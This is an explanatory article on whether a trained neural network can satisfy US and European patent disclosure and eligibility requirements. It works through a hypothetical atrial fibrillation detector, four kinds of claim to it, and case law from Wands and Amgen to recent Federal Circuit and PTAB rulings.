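# Whether a trained neural network can satisfy patent disclosure requirements

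## What a patent must disclose and what a trained network consists of

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, in most countries for twenty years from filing. In return, the inventor publishes a description good enough for others in the field to carry the invention out. Patent law developed around things that people design part by part, such as engines, locks and chemical processes. With an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind most current artificial intelligence, engineers design the general layout and a procedure for adjusting it, then run that procedure on a large collection of examples. The finished program's behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. It is therefore unclear whether an inventor can describe such a program well enough to earn a patent, and what the description would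 have to contain.

### The exchange behind a patent

In *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi*, a 2023 ruling on antibody patents, the U.S. Supreme Court described a patent as a "bargain" in which the inventor gets temporary protection from competitors and brings new technology into the public domain by disclosing it. *Policy Underlying 35 U.S.C. 112(a)*, from the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), states that once a patent issues, anyone may use the information in it for further research, subject to the owner's right to exclude others while the patent lasts.

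A hinge can close a door without a spring if its two halves meet on a sloping surface, so that opening the door lifts it and its own weight then swings it shut. A patent on this hinge would include a specification, the descriptive part, with drawings, a range of workable slopes and perhaps a note on cutting the metal. Its claims are the numbered sentences at the end that define what others may not do without permission. One might read: "A hinge comprising two leaves joined by a pin, in which the leaves bear on each other along a sloping surface, so that opening the door raises it." Anyone who sells such a hinge without permission infringes, regardless of the metal or the kind of door.

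The inventor could have made a narrower claim, such as a brass hinge with a slope of exactly 20 degrees, or tried for a broader one, such as any hinge that closes a door without a spring. The broader claim would cover hinges that work by magnets, which the specification does not mention. Patent lawyers call a claimed class a genus and a single member of it a species, and much of the law of disclosure deals with inventors who describe a few species and claim a large genus.

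Courts and patent offices judge a disclosure from the standpoint of a hypothetical reader called the skilled person. The European Patent Office (EPO) assumes in its examination guidelines that this reader knows what the field's basic handbooks and textbooks contain and has the usual means for routine experiments. For the hinge, the skilled person is a competent metalworker, so the specification can leave out how to drill a hole. For a medical neural network, the skilled person would more likely be a machine-learning engineer working with a cardiologist.

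In the United States, section 112(a) of title 35 of the U.S. Code, *§ 112. Specification*, requires "a written description of the invention", and of how to make and use it, "in such full, clear, concise, and exact terms as to enable" any skilled person to do the same. It also requires the "best mode", the inventor's preferred way of carrying out the invention, though since a 2011 reform courts no longer invalidate a patent for omitting it. *Article 83 Disclosure of the invention* of the European Patent Convention, the treaty under which the EPO grants patents, requires an application to disclose the invention "in a manner sufficiently clear and complete" for a skilled person to carry it out.

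US law derives two requirements from the statutory text, enablement and written description. Under enablement, the specification must teach a skilled person to make and use everything claimed without undue experimentation, meaning more trial and error than the law lets a patent leave to its reader. Under written description, it must show that the inventor possessed what the patent claims. The European requirement, sufficiency of disclosure, resembles enablement because the skilled person must be able to carry out the invention across the claim without undue burden. Article 83 contains no separate test of possession.

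The USPTO tells its examiners to treat written description as "separate and distinct" from enablement, so a US applicant can satisfy one and fail the other. In Europe, according to the EPO's case law summary *Sufficiency of disclosure*, the applicant must disclose at least one way of carrying out the invention, and one way is enough only if it lets the skilled person carry out the invention across the whole range of the claim. In both the US and Europe, the disclosure must be adequate when the inventor files, so an applicant cannot use a later, improved version of the network to fill a gap in the original text.

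### How training makes a network

Suppose a company wants to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers that raises the risk of stroke. Following the usual procedure, it collects 200,000 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and cardiologists label each one as showing atrial fibrillation or not.

The engineers begin with an architecture, which specifies the network's layers, their connections and the operations they perform. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the outcome on. The network takes the voltages of a recording as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the engineers treat as the probability of atrial fibrillation. In symbols, *p* = *f*(*x*; *w*), where *x* is the recording, *w* the full set of weights and *f*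 the architecture. The 5 million weights start at random values, so the untrained network's outputs are arbitrary.

Training replaces the random values with useful ones. For each recording the software compares the output *p* with the cardiologist's label *y*, which is 1 for atrial fibrillation and 0 otherwise, and computes a penalty. A common choice is

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

If the patient does have atrial fibrillation and the network gives 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11. If it gives 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. The software averages the penalty over a small batch of recordings, calculates for every weight which direction of change would reduce that average, and moves each weight a little way in that direction:

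*w* ← *w* − *η* × (gradient of the average penalty),

where *η* sets the size of the step. With batches of 100, one pass through the 200,000 recordings takes 2,000 such updates, and fifty passes take 100,000.

The training recipe is everything in this procedure except the data. It consists of the penalty (or objective), the optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into steps), the schedule, the settings, the software and the random choices. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order in which recordings are used. Changing only the seed generally produces different weights.

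The data determine what the network can learn. If all the recordings come from elderly hospital patients on one make of machine, the same recipe produces a detector for those patients and machines, which may work poorly for a young runner with a smartwatch. An applicant who gives only the number of recordings therefore tells the skilled person rather little. *2026 EPO Guidelines*, by the patent attorneys Marks & Clerk, interprets the latest revision as a reminder to disclose training datasets.

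When training ends, the company saves the weights. Together with the architecture, they determine exactly what the network computes, so the company can throw away the recordings and the recipe and still run the detector. *Disclosing AI Inventions* (2021), by the patent law firm Oblon, bases its account of the disclosure problem on this difference between the training process and the trained model. Engineers can describe the training algorithm with flow charts, formulas and pseudocode, as they would any other program, but the trained model is a table of numbers that means little even to an expert. IBM, which Oblon quotes, told the USPTO that inventors may know the input and output of an AI invention while "the logic in between is in some respects unknown". Oblon attributes the obscurity partly to the weights being "randomly produced". That is only partly right, because the starting values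 are random but each later change follows from the data and the objective. The table is hard to read because 5 million small adjustments together produce one behaviour, and no single weight accounts for a recognisable part of it.

A metalworker who studies the drawing of the sloping hinge can see why the door shuts. An engineer who has only the network's architecture has an untrained network whose outputs are guesses. With the data and the training recipe as well, the engineer can train a network of the same kind, at some cost. With the architecture and the weights, the engineer has the company's own detector but not an explanation of how the company produced it. Which of these a patent needs to disclose depends on what it claims.

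### Four claims to one network

To measure how well the detector works, the company sets aside 10,000 further recordings that it does not use in training. Half of them show atrial fibrillation. The proportion matters because if only one recording in twenty showed it, a program that always answered "no" would be 95% accurate. The network classifies 9,500 of the test recordings correctly, an accuracy of 95%. The company could then claim its invention in any of the following ways.

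1. The weights claim: "A neural network for detecting atrial fibrillation in a heart recording, having the architecture set out in the specification and the 5,000,000 weights listed in its annex."
2. The recipe claim: "A neural network for detecting atrial fibrillation in a heart recording, made by training the architecture set out in the specification on the 200,000 labelled recordings described there, using the training recipe described there and any seed."
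3. The architecture claim: "A neural network having the architecture set out in the specification, which detects atrial fibrillation in heart recordings with an accuracy of at least 95% on the test set."
4. The result claim: "A neural network which detects atrial fibrillation in heart recordings with an accuracy of at least 95% on the test set."

The weights claim covers one exact network, so a competitor infringes by copying the company's file but not by repeating the training with another seed. A court might have to decide whether a copy with a few weights changed in the last decimal place also infringes, since courts sometimes extend a claim to trivial variants.

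The competitor who used the other seed also infringes the recipe claim. The claim covers every network that the disclosed training can produce, including those that perform poorly, because it sets no minimum accuracy.

The architecture claim specifies the network's layout but not its training data or training method. A rival hospital that trains the same layout on its own patients, by its own method, infringes if its network reaches 95% accuracy. If the software stores each weight in 32 bits, the weights have 2 to the power of 160 million possible settings, a number with about 48 million digits. The claim covers every setting that reaches the stated accuracy, and nobody knows how many do or what most of them are.

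The result claim does not specify even the network's layout. Like a claim to every hinge that closes a door without a spring, it covers any network that does the job, including designs nobody had thought of when the company filed.

### Eligibility, a separate gate

An invention must be of a kind that patents can protect before disclosure matters. In the United States, section 101 of the patent statute governs this eligibility. Courts read it as excluding laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. Since the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*, they have asked whether a claim is directed to one of these and, if so, whether it adds an "inventive concept" that makes the claim eligible.

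The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, applied that test to machine learning in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* in April 2025. Recentive owned four patents on scheduling television broadcasts with machine learning, and one specification allowed for "any suitable machine learning technology". The court held the claims ineligible, but it confined its holding to patents that claim "the application of generic machine learning to new data environments" and disclose no improvement to the models themselves, as Sheppard Mullin's *Not A Categorical Ban* (2026) recounts. Recentive sought a rehearing, arguing among other things that the court had turned eligibility into an enablement requirement that belongs in section 112. Fed Circuit Blog's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* reproduces the question. The Federal Circuit denied the request in July 2025, and the Supreme Court declined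 to hear the case that December, as IPWatchdog reported in *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive's Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025).

Two Federal Circuit rulings in 2026 took the same approach, though both are nonprecedential and so do not bind later panels. *Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026) rejected claims that applied case-based reasoning, an established AI technique, to questions typed or spoken in ordinary language. The claims failed even though nobody had used the technique there before, because novelty is a separate inquiry. *Dental Monitoring SAS v. Align Technology, Inc.* (2026), decided in July, involved patents similar to the heart detector. They covered methods in which a neural network examines phone pictures of a patient's teeth, and one claim required training on more than 1,000 labelled images of patients wearing aligners.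 The court held that training on particular data is "incident to the very nature of machine learning" and improves no technology. It also counted the specifications' list of well-known networks to choose from against the patent owner.

By that reasoning, training on 200,000 labelled heart recordings would not make a detector with an off-the-shelf architecture patent-eligible. The result claim looks especially vulnerable, because the court in *Rensselaer* repeated that "functional, result-focused language" supplies no inventive concept. Neither ruling dealt with a claim to exact weights.

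Machine learning claims can still be eligible, however. Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning* cites *McRO v. Bandai Namco* (2016), in which the Federal Circuit upheld claims to automatic lip-synchronisation because they set out specific rules that differed from what human animators did. The USPTO went further in September 2025, when one of its review panels accepted a method of training a model on new tasks while protecting what it had learned on earlier ones. Kim (2025), in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, added the decision to the examiners' manual. That memo ties eligibility to disclosure, since the specification must describe an improvement in enough detail for a skilled person to recognise it, and merely asserting one is not enough. Glass and Keane (2026), in *Patent Eligibility Bulletin*, describe the USPTO as increasingly permissive and the Federal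 Circuit as strict, so a company may well obtain a patent that it later loses in litigation. The Supreme Court has shown no wish to intervene, and on November 16, 2026 it refused two more petitions on the eligibility of computer-related inventions, as Brachmann (2026) reported in *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*.

In Europe, the question is whether an invention has technical character. The EPO's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a section of its guidelines, classes neural networks, trained or not, as abstract mathematics in themselves. They contribute to an invention when they serve a technical purpose, and the guidelines give the example of a network that identifies irregular heartbeats in a heart-monitoring apparatus. According to the guidelines quoted in Kluwer Patent Blog's *EPO Guidelines on patentability of artificial intelligence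 and machine learning* (2018), sorting images or audio signals by low-level features is technical, but sorting documents purely by their text is not. A calculation can also count as technical because of its "potential technical effect", the effect its numerical output would have in its intended technical use. Mondaq's *Revised EPO Guidelines* traces this idea to decision G 1/19. The atrial fibrillation detector should meet the European test fairly easily, at least if its claims tie the network to heart recordings. A claim to the 5 million numbers alone, with no stated use, would be weaker.

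An eligible claim can still fail for lack of disclosure. In the dental case, Align had also argued that the claims were invalid under section 112, but the court left that argument undecided because it had already found the claims ineligible. Even if the heart detector's architecture is a real improvement on earlier networks and all four claims are eligible, the company still has to show that its specification supports each of them.

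## Enablement in the United States: teaching others to make and use the invention

Building an invention from a patent almost always takes some trial and error. A metalworker making the sloping hinge may spoil a piece of brass before the door closes properly, and an engineer training the heart detector may have to restart a run after a software fault. US law allows a patent to require some experimentation, as long as it is not undue. A broader claim usually requires more.

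### The eight Wands factors

Courts and examiners judge experimentation with a test from the Federal Circuit's *In Re Jack R. Wands, Vincent R. Zurawski, Jr., and Hubert J.P. Schoemaker* (1988), a case about a laboratory test for hepatitis B. The court listed eight factors. For the heart detector they raise roughly these questions:

1. Quantity of experimentation: how many training runs would an engineer need, and how much new data?
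2. Guidance: how much of the training recipe does the specification give?
3. Working examples: does it report a network that the company actually trained and tested?
4. Nature of the invention: is this a routine classifier or something untried?
5. Prior art: what had others already published about networks for heart recordings?
6. Skill: what can a machine-learning engineer working with a cardiologist do unaided?
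7. Predictability: does the same recipe reliably give a network of similar quality?
8. Breadth: how many kinds of network does the claim cover?

No single factor settles the matter, and the court declined to set a numerical limit on failed attempts.

The inventors in *Wands* worked with antibodies, proteins that the immune system makes to bind to a particular target. They found that one type, IgM, could detect a protein on the surface of the hepatitis B virus with unexpected sensitivity, and they claimed the test with any IgM antibody that bound the protein tightly enough. To obtain such an antibody, a laboratory immunises mice with the viral protein, fuses their antibody-making cells with tumour cells that can divide indefinitely, grows the hybrid cells separately and checks what each one secretes. The patent office conceded that these steps were well known or adequately described, but it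 rejected the claims because it considered the results too unpredictable.

The inventors' first four fusions failed. The next six gave 143 hybrid cell lines whose antibodies bound strongly, and the inventors analysed nine of them and froze the rest. Four of the nine met the claim, three produced the wrong type of antibody, and two produced IgM antibodies whose binding strength nobody had measured. The patent office calculated a success rate of 2.8% by dividing four by all 143 cell lines, while the inventors calculated 44% by counting only the nine they had analysed.

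The court sided with the inventors. It pointed out that under the patent office's method, saving more untested cell lines would make an invention seem less predictable. It also treated an "experiment" in this field as the whole procedure, from immunising the mouse to screening the antibodies. The inventors had completed that procedure three times and obtained a qualifying antibody every time.

Engineers screen networks in much the same way. They commonly train several with different seeds or settings and keep the one that scores best on recordings held back from training. A computer can score 10,000 heart recordings quickly. If it took five runs to get one good detector, a court applying *Wands* would probably call the work routine, provided the specification explains what to run. Judge Pauline Newman, one of the three judges in *Wands*, disagreed with part of the ruling because she thought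 four successful antibodies were too few to support a claim to the whole class. The Supreme Court took up a similar concern 35 years later.

### Amgen v. Sanofi and the claim to a whole class

*Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), which described a patent as a bargain, concerned antibodies that lower cholesterol. Liver receptors help remove LDL ("bad") cholesterol from the blood, and a protein called PCSK9 interferes with them. Amgen made antibodies that block PCSK9 by binding to the spot where it would attach to a receptor.

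The dispute arose from how Amgen had defined its invention. According to Goodwin's *Supreme Court Affirms Amgen Patents’ Invalidity in Closely Watched Enablement Case* (2023), the claims covered every antibody that bound to certain places on PCSK9 and blocked it, regardless of the antibody's sequence or structure. The specification gave the amino acid sequences of 26 such antibodies, but the class potentially included millions.

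The USPTO's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024) quotes the Court's central rule for such claims, "The more one claims, the more one must enable", and explains that a patent on an entire class must enable a skilled person to make and use the entire class. The inventor does not have to describe every member and may leave the reader a reasonable amount of experimentation. What is reasonable depends on the invention and its field.

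Amgen argued that its specification met this standard because it gave two methods for finding more antibodies. The "roadmap" told scientists to generate a range of antibodies, then test which ones bound to PCSK9 in the right place and blocked it. Under "conservative substitution", scientists would start from one of the 26 known antibodies, replace some of its amino acids with similar ones, and test the result. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion for a unanimous Court called these methods "little more than two research assignments", the biotechnology news service BioWorld reported. The roadmap described the trial and error by which Amgen had found its own antibodies, so a scientist who followed it would have to repeat that research and make each new candidate before knowing whether it worked.

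The Court also said that an inventor may be able to claim a class after giving only a few examples if the patent discloses a "general quality" that runs through the class and makes its members fit for the purpose. Readers can then use that quality to identify which other members will work. Amgen disclosed no such quality, and its claims failed.

The idea comes from one of three older Supreme Court cases on which the Court relied. In *O'Reilly v. Morse* (1854), Samuel Morse kept his patent on the telegraph he had built but lost a claim to every use of electromagnetism to print characters at a distance. In *The Incandescent Lamp Patent* (1895), William Sawyer and Albon Man had made a lamp with a glowing conductor of carbonised paper and claimed all carbonised fibrous or textile materials. Thomas Edison's lamps used bamboo, which he had found after testing many other plant materials, most of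 which worked badly. Knowing that a material was fibrous therefore did not show whether it would work, and the Court upheld only the claim to carbonised paper. In *Holland Furniture v. Perkins Glue* (1928), the patent owner had found a starch glue that worked as well as animal glue on wood veneer, and claimed all starch glues that did so. The Court rejected the claim because it defined the starch by what the glue could do, so a reader would have had to experiment to find out which starches qualified.

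A general quality in a neural network would be a design feature that reliably makes it good at the task. In atrial fibrillation, the intervals between heartbeats become irregular. Suppose the company showed, across many designs and datasets, that a network detects the condition accurately whenever its first layer measures those intervals in a certain way. That finding could support a claim to all networks with such a layer, but it would not support a claim to networks without one, however accurate they were.

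The Federal Circuit has said that *Amgen* left *Wands* undisturbed and that "undue" and "unreasonable" experimentation mean the same thing. But the two cases are hard to reconcile because both involved scientists who made antibodies and screened them. The outcomes may differ because the courts asked different questions. In *Wands*, the court asked how reliably the procedure gave the reader a qualifying antibody. A scientist in *Amgen* could presumably have found one too, but the courts asked how much of a class of millions the specification would enable that scientist to make. A company defending a patent on its network will want a judge to ask the question from *Wands*, while its challenger will prefer the one from *Amgen*.

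### The 2024 guidelines and the rulings after Amgen

The guidelines, which took effect in January 2024, direct examiners to keep applying the eight factors in every field of technology. The USPTO reasoned that the Supreme Court's principle is not limited to biotechnology, because the Court had applied it to telegraphs and glues as well as antibodies. The guidelines do not have the force of law, but they summarise three Federal Circuit rulings that followed *Amgen*, two of which are closely relevant to neural networks.

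In *Medytox v. Galderma* (2023), the claim covered a botulinum toxin treatment to which at least 50% of patients responded. The court read this as a range from 50% to 100%. The specification contained at most three examples above 50%, and the patent office's appeal board had found that a skilled person could not get beyond 62% without undue experimentation. The claim failed because the specification did not teach how to reach the upper part of the range. A claim to a neural network with "at least 95%" accuracy likewise sets a minimum without stating an upper limit.

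*In re Starrett* (2023), a nonprecedential decision, concerned an application on "augmented telepathic data" with a machine-learning element. The claim used "or" 47 times and so covered more than 140 trillion variants, and the specification did not explain how its parts would work. The applicant replied that the components were well known. In *The Federal Circuit Hints At Enablement Requirements For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Inventions*, Phelan (2023) reads the ruling as a sign that applicants must explain how their machine learning operates, though he acknowledges that the court did not analyse that element separately. The claim was so vague that it would probably have failed without the machine learning. The case is more useful for showing that using well-known components helps an applicant but does not replace an explanation of what is new.

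The remaining ruling, *Baxalta v. Genentech* (2023), closely resembled *Amgen*. The patent claimed a class of potentially millions of antibodies but disclosed eleven, along with a screening method. The court held that finding the others by random trial and error, without more, is unreasonable experimentation.

The Federal Circuit took up the same issue again in *Wyeth LLC v. AstraZeneca Pharmaceuticals LP* (July 2026). Wyeth had patented a way of treating lung cancer that resists two existing drugs. The claims called for a daily "unit dosage" of any compound that binds irreversibly to a certain site on a growth-related protein. The specification named three compounds and reported laboratory experiments on cancer cells. For patients, it gave a projected total of about 1 to 1,000 milligrams a day and left the exact amount to the practitioner's judgment. A jury upheld the patents and awarded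 $107.5 million, but the trial judge set the verdict aside and the Federal Circuit agreed.

The specification gave no example of a dose for a patient and no way to work one out from the laboratory results. For two of the three compounds, unrebutted evidence showed that every dose high enough to work was more than patients could tolerate. The specification also described dosing as specific to each individual, which made it harder for Wyeth to argue that finding the dose was routine. The court held that a skilled person's knowledge may supplement a disclosure but cannot replace it. It added that inventors may still patent a treatment with a range of doses and no clinical data, but Wyeth's claims required doses suitable for patients, and the specification did not teach the reader how to find them.

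A patent on a neural network could easily have the same defect. A specification might give the step size *η* as "between 0.000001 and 1, as the skilled person sees fit". Training often breaks down at the top of that range and may make almost no progress in the time available at the bottom. Without guidance on how to choose, the engineer has to find workable values by experiment. There could also be a gap like the one between laboratory and patient. If the company claimed a detector for smartwatch users but had tested only hospital recordings, it would need to explain how a reader could get from those recordings to a detector that works on smartwatches.

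### When the patent leaves out a component

Companies often prefer to keep their training data or trained network secret, even when they want to patent a system that depends on it. The Federal Circuit dealt with an early version of this problem in *White Consolidated Industries Inc v. Vega Servo-Control Inc* (1983). The patent covered a control system for machine tools that included a program for translating instructions into a form the machine could use. The specification named a suitable program, SPLIT, but did not disclose its contents.

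SPLIT was a trade secret of Sundstrand, the previous owner of the business, and could only be obtained by buying it from Sundstrand. According to the findings reproduced on the legal database vLex, the trial judge found that the translator was an integral part of the system and that SPLIT was the only program of its type known to work in it at the time. Without SPLIT, according to The IT Law Wiki, a skilled programmer would have needed a great deal of experimentation to develop a workable substitute. There was evidence that this would take one person a year and a half to two years, which the Federal Circuit considered clearly unreasonable, so the patent was invalid.

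White's patent failed because the missing program was secret, essential, and had no known substitute. An inventor can name a branded part if the reader can use other known parts in its place.

In *Wands*, by contrast, nobody disputed that the mice, the viral protein and the tumour cells were all available to the public. The heart detector's starting material is the 200,000 labelled recordings, and patient privacy may well prevent the company from releasing them. If public collections of heart recordings would train an equally good network, the company could say so in the specification and show the results. If only its own recordings work, the company is in much the same position as White. A detector built on another company's unpublished network would raise a similar problem, because the supplier could withdraw access or change the network after the patent issued.

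### Two machine-learning appeals

Applicants can appeal an examiner's rejection of their claims to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, part of the USPTO. Two of the Board's decisions on machine learning reached opposite results.

*Ex parte Lev*, decided in June 2024, concerned a method for finding unusual records in data without labelled examples. It used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial examples, another learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The examiner rejected the claims for lack of enablement and listed 18 things missing from the specification. A March 2026 Sterne Kessler article on the Board's rulings names six of them: the loss functions (training objectives), pseudocode, the parameters or weights, the layout of the architecture, the unlabelled data, and an analysis of whether training would converge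 and remain stable. The specification also had no working example.

The applicants argued that only their way of manipulating the data was new, so they could treat the network as a black box in the specification. Generative adversarial networks were a mature technique, with more than 10,000 results on Google Scholar, and the Board accepted that the state of the art and the skill of practitioners both counted in the applicants' favour. But it upheld the rejection. The applicants had described the task in the specification as "extremely complex", and the Board concluded that general knowledge could not make up for the lack of detail about how to carry it out.

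In January 2026 the Board reversed a rejection in *Ex parte Husain*. SparkCognition's application described a sonar system for underwater vehicles, in which a machine-learning model builds images from signals received by several arrays. Solve Intelligence's *PTAB Case Studies of AI Disclosure Requirements* recounts the decision. The examiner had objected that the specification named no particular type of model, number of layers or training step, and gave no specific examples. The Board found that the specification explained in more than 35 paragraphs how to generate and train various kinds of model, and that a skilled person could select a suitable one. It also cited the examiners' manual, which says that a lack of working examples should never be the only reason for an enablement rejection.

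The Board also reasoned that algorithm-level detail was not always necessary, particularly when the claim set no level of performance, such as a degree of reduction in sonar interference. This point matters for the heart detector. The Board's reasoning makes sense because a mediocre network satisfies a claim that requires only that a network produce sonar images, and a reader can build a mediocre network from fairly general instructions. Solve Intelligence quotes the remark in its discussion of section 112 as a whole and reports that the enablement ruling followed similar reasoning to the written description ruling.

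The training instructions are a more likely explanation for the different outcome in *Lev* than the lack of a performance requirement. *Husain*'s specification explained at length how to train a model, while the applicants in *Lev* maintained that they did not have to describe their network at all. The examiner in *Lev* had also itemised what was missing, while the examiner in *Husain* had relied, for enablement, on the absence of examples. The lack of a performance requirement probably does not separate the cases, because the claims in *Lev* may not have set one either. Sterne Kessler's account of *Lev* mentions no accuracy target and traces the rejection to missing detail and the complexity of the task.

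Sterne Kessler suggests treating the 18 items as a checklist of what examiners may expect. This is sensible drafting advice, but the applicant in *Husain* omitted several of them, including the architecture, and still succeeded. Liang and Hardy (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Patents Overcome §112 Requirements?*, draw a distinction that fits both decisions. They think a thin specification may survive if it uses models that were already well known, but that relying on common knowledge works less well when the patent claims a new or improved model.

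### The cost of relying on the reader's knowledge

An applicant who relies on a skilled person's knowledge to fill gaps in the disclosure could win the argument on enablement but give the examiner a new ground for rejection. Under section 103 of the patent statute, an inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious to that same skilled person in light of earlier work. The Board in *Husain* noted that its decision rested in large part on SparkCognition's assertion that skilled people already knew certain aspects of the invention, and it encouraged the examiner to consider those statements if the application went any further.

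The heart detector's specification might leave out the optimiser, the training schedule and the way the company prepared the recordings. If the examiner objects, the company might answer that any competent engineer could have chosen them. The examiner might then cite an earlier paper on classifying heart recordings and ask why the same engineer could not have arrived at the whole detector.

Helm and Murray (2026), in *Fed. Circ. In July*, describe the same tension in *Wyeth*. Drug companies often defend a patent against an obviousness challenge by stressing how unpredictable dosing is, which makes it hard to argue that finding the dose takes only routine work.

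The two arguments are compatible if they concern different parts of the invention. A company with a new architecture can describe it completely and rely on common knowledge for an ordinary optimiser. If the novelty is instead an unusual training method, the specification has to describe that method in detail, but the architecture can be standard. A company that only applied familiar methods to a new set of recordings can hardly make either argument, and its patent may fail the eligibility requirement before enablement matters, as the dental imaging case showed.

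### The four claims to the heart detector

The weights claim is the easiest to enable. An engineer who loads the listed weights has the claimed network without doing any training, so questions about seeds, data and predictability do not arise. The specification still has to explain how to use the network, including how to prepare a recording for it. If the company trained on voltages sampled 500 times a second, the specification needs a sentence saying so, because an engineer who supplies 250 samples a second may otherwise get useless outputs from an exact copy of the network.

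Whether the recipe claim is enabled depends mainly on access to the recordings. If the engineer can obtain them and the recipe is complete, each new seed yields another network within the claim. The company is then in a stronger position than the inventors in *Wands*, who had to discard cell lines that did not qualify. Because the claim requires networks "for detecting atrial fibrillation", a challenger would look for seeds with which training fails. Occasional failures would probably do little harm, but in *Wyeth* the Federal Circuit repeated that a patent can be invalid if a significant number of variants do not work and the reader must experiment unduly as a result. The company could protect itself by reporting, say, twenty runs with different seeds and the accuracy of each. Without the recordings, the engineer cannot make the claimed network, because the claim specifies those recordings.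 The company would then face a more severe form of the problem that defeated White's patent, since even two years of work would not recreate the same patients' data.

The architecture claim is harder to judge. In its favour, training differs from the roadmap in *Amgen*. The roadmap required scientists to make candidates and then find out which ones worked, while training adjusts the weights step by step towards better answers. If the specification includes the training recipe, an engineer whose network falls short of 95% can run it again with another seed. The enormous number of possible weight settings should not be decisive. In its ruling against Amgen, before the case reached the Supreme Court, the Federal Circuit said that the effort needed to make every member of a class does not settle the question by itself.

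The main objection is that the claim is too broad. It covers the rival hospital's network, whose training method the specification never mentions, and every accuracy from 95% to 100%. The company's own network scored exactly 95%, so its only working example is at the bottom of that range. If that network is typical of what the recipe produces, about half of the networks that other engineers train from it will fall slightly short of 95%, which they can overcome by routine repetition. But the specification doesn't explain how to reach 99%, and after *Medytox*, a challenger would very likely start with that gap. The company could reduce the risk by claiming a narrower band of accuracy that its recipe demonstrably reaches, and by limiting the claim to networks trained in the way it discloses. It would also have to release the 10,000 test recordings, because without them nobody could tell which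 networks the claim covers.

The result claim almost certainly fails. Like Morse, the company would be claiming an effect however anyone achieves it, based on one network. Engineers know many architectures and could try them on heart recordings until one reaches 95%, but this is the kind of research assignment that the Supreme Court rejected in *Amgen*. More examples would help only a little, since Amgen disclosed 26 and still lost.

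In response to *Husain*, the company might delete the accuracy figure and claim any neural network that detects atrial fibrillation. That claim would be easier to enable, because a reader could meet it with a mediocre network. But it would also cover mediocre networks that other people had built before the company filed, and a patent cannot cover what already exists.

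## Written description in the United States: showing that the inventor had the invention

A patent's written description must show what the inventor had invented by the filing date. Lawyers long disputed whether the statute required this separately from enablement, until the full Federal Circuit held in *Ariad Pharmaceuticals v. Eli Lilly* (2010) that it does.

### Possession in Ariad v. Eli Lilly

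The opinion, published in the World Intellectual Property Organization's collection of judgments, concerned NF-κB, a protein that switches on genes that help the body fight infection but does harm when it is too active. The inventors discovered the protein and patented methods of reducing its activity with any substance that would do so. Their specification suggested three kinds of molecule that might work. It gave no example of the first kind, and for the second it named a single natural protein, whose sequence the inventors disclosed only in 1991, two years after the filing date that counted. It proposed structures for the third kind but gave too little evidence that they would reduce NF-κB's activity. A jury upheld the claims, but the court overturned the verdict.

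The court's test requires the specification to reasonably convey to a skilled person that the inventor had "possession" of the claimed subject matter when filing. The court conceded that this word "has never been very enlightening" and offered a fuller version, "possession as shown in the disclosure". Laboratory notebooks therefore can't fill a gap in the specification. If the heart detector's maker has the trained network on its servers but leaves it out of the patent, the copy on the servers can't show possession.

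A specification can enable something without describing it. The court gave the example of a chemist who discloses a methyl compound. A skilled reader might make the propyl and butyl versions by a similar process, but the patent cannot claim them unless the chemist indicates that they were also part of the invention. Similarly, an engineer with suitable recordings could relabel them and train the heart detector's architecture to find atrial flutter, a related rhythm disorder. If the specification mentions only fibrillation, the company has probably enabled a flutter detector without describing it.

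The court wanted to stop inventors from claiming work they had left to others. It repeated an older remark that a patent "is not a hunting license", meaning that a patent is a reward for finishing a search rather than starting one.

### Two ways to describe a class

An inventor can describe a claimed genus by disclosing either a representative number of species or structural features common to the members that let a skilled person "visualize or recognize" them. In *Ariad*, the court set no minimum number of species, because the number depends on the invention and changes as a field progresses, but it said that defining a class by its function is usually not enough. The court had earlier rejected a claim to the DNA for insulin in all mammals because the claim defined the DNA by its function and not its structure. Functional wording can suffice where the field has established a correlation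 between structure and function, as the court held in *Enzo v. Gen-Probe*.

Two rulings in late 2025 show how strictly the Federal Circuit now applies the written description requirement. In the first, Duke University and Allergan owned a patent on treating hair loss with compounds related to prostaglandin F, a hormone-like substance. Allergan sells one of these compounds as Latisse, which makes eyelashes grow. Sandoz, which sells a generic version, admitted infringement but challenged the validity of one claim of the patent. A jury awarded Allergan $39 million, and the Federal Circuit reversed in November 2025 (Alston & Bird, *Patent Case Summaries*, 2025). The specification broadly described billions of compounds, while the claim covered 1,620 according to Allergan's expert and 4,230 according to Sandoz's. (The original opinion swapped these figures, and the Federal Circuit's *Errata* (2026)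 corrects them.) The court found that the specification described neither a representative set of the claimed compounds nor a shared structure that would lead a reader to them.

Two weeks later Judge Lourie (2025), in *Seagen Inc. v. Daiichi Sankyo Company, Ltd*, overturned a $41.8 million award on similar grounds. The patent covered a cancer treatment in which an antibody carries a toxic drug to tumour cells, and the link between antibody and drug can include a chain of amino acids. Seagen's claim, filed in 2019, called for a chain of four, each of them glycine or phenylalanine. Phenylalanine comes in two mirror-image forms, so each position had three options and there were 3⁴ = 81 possible chains. Seagen needed the claim to date from its 2004 application, because Daiichi Sankyo had made public Enhertu, a drug with such a chain, in 2015. The 2004 application allowed 83 options at each position,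 or 83⁴, which is more than 47 million chains. These included the 81 claimed chains, about one in every 586,000, but nothing in the application singled them out.

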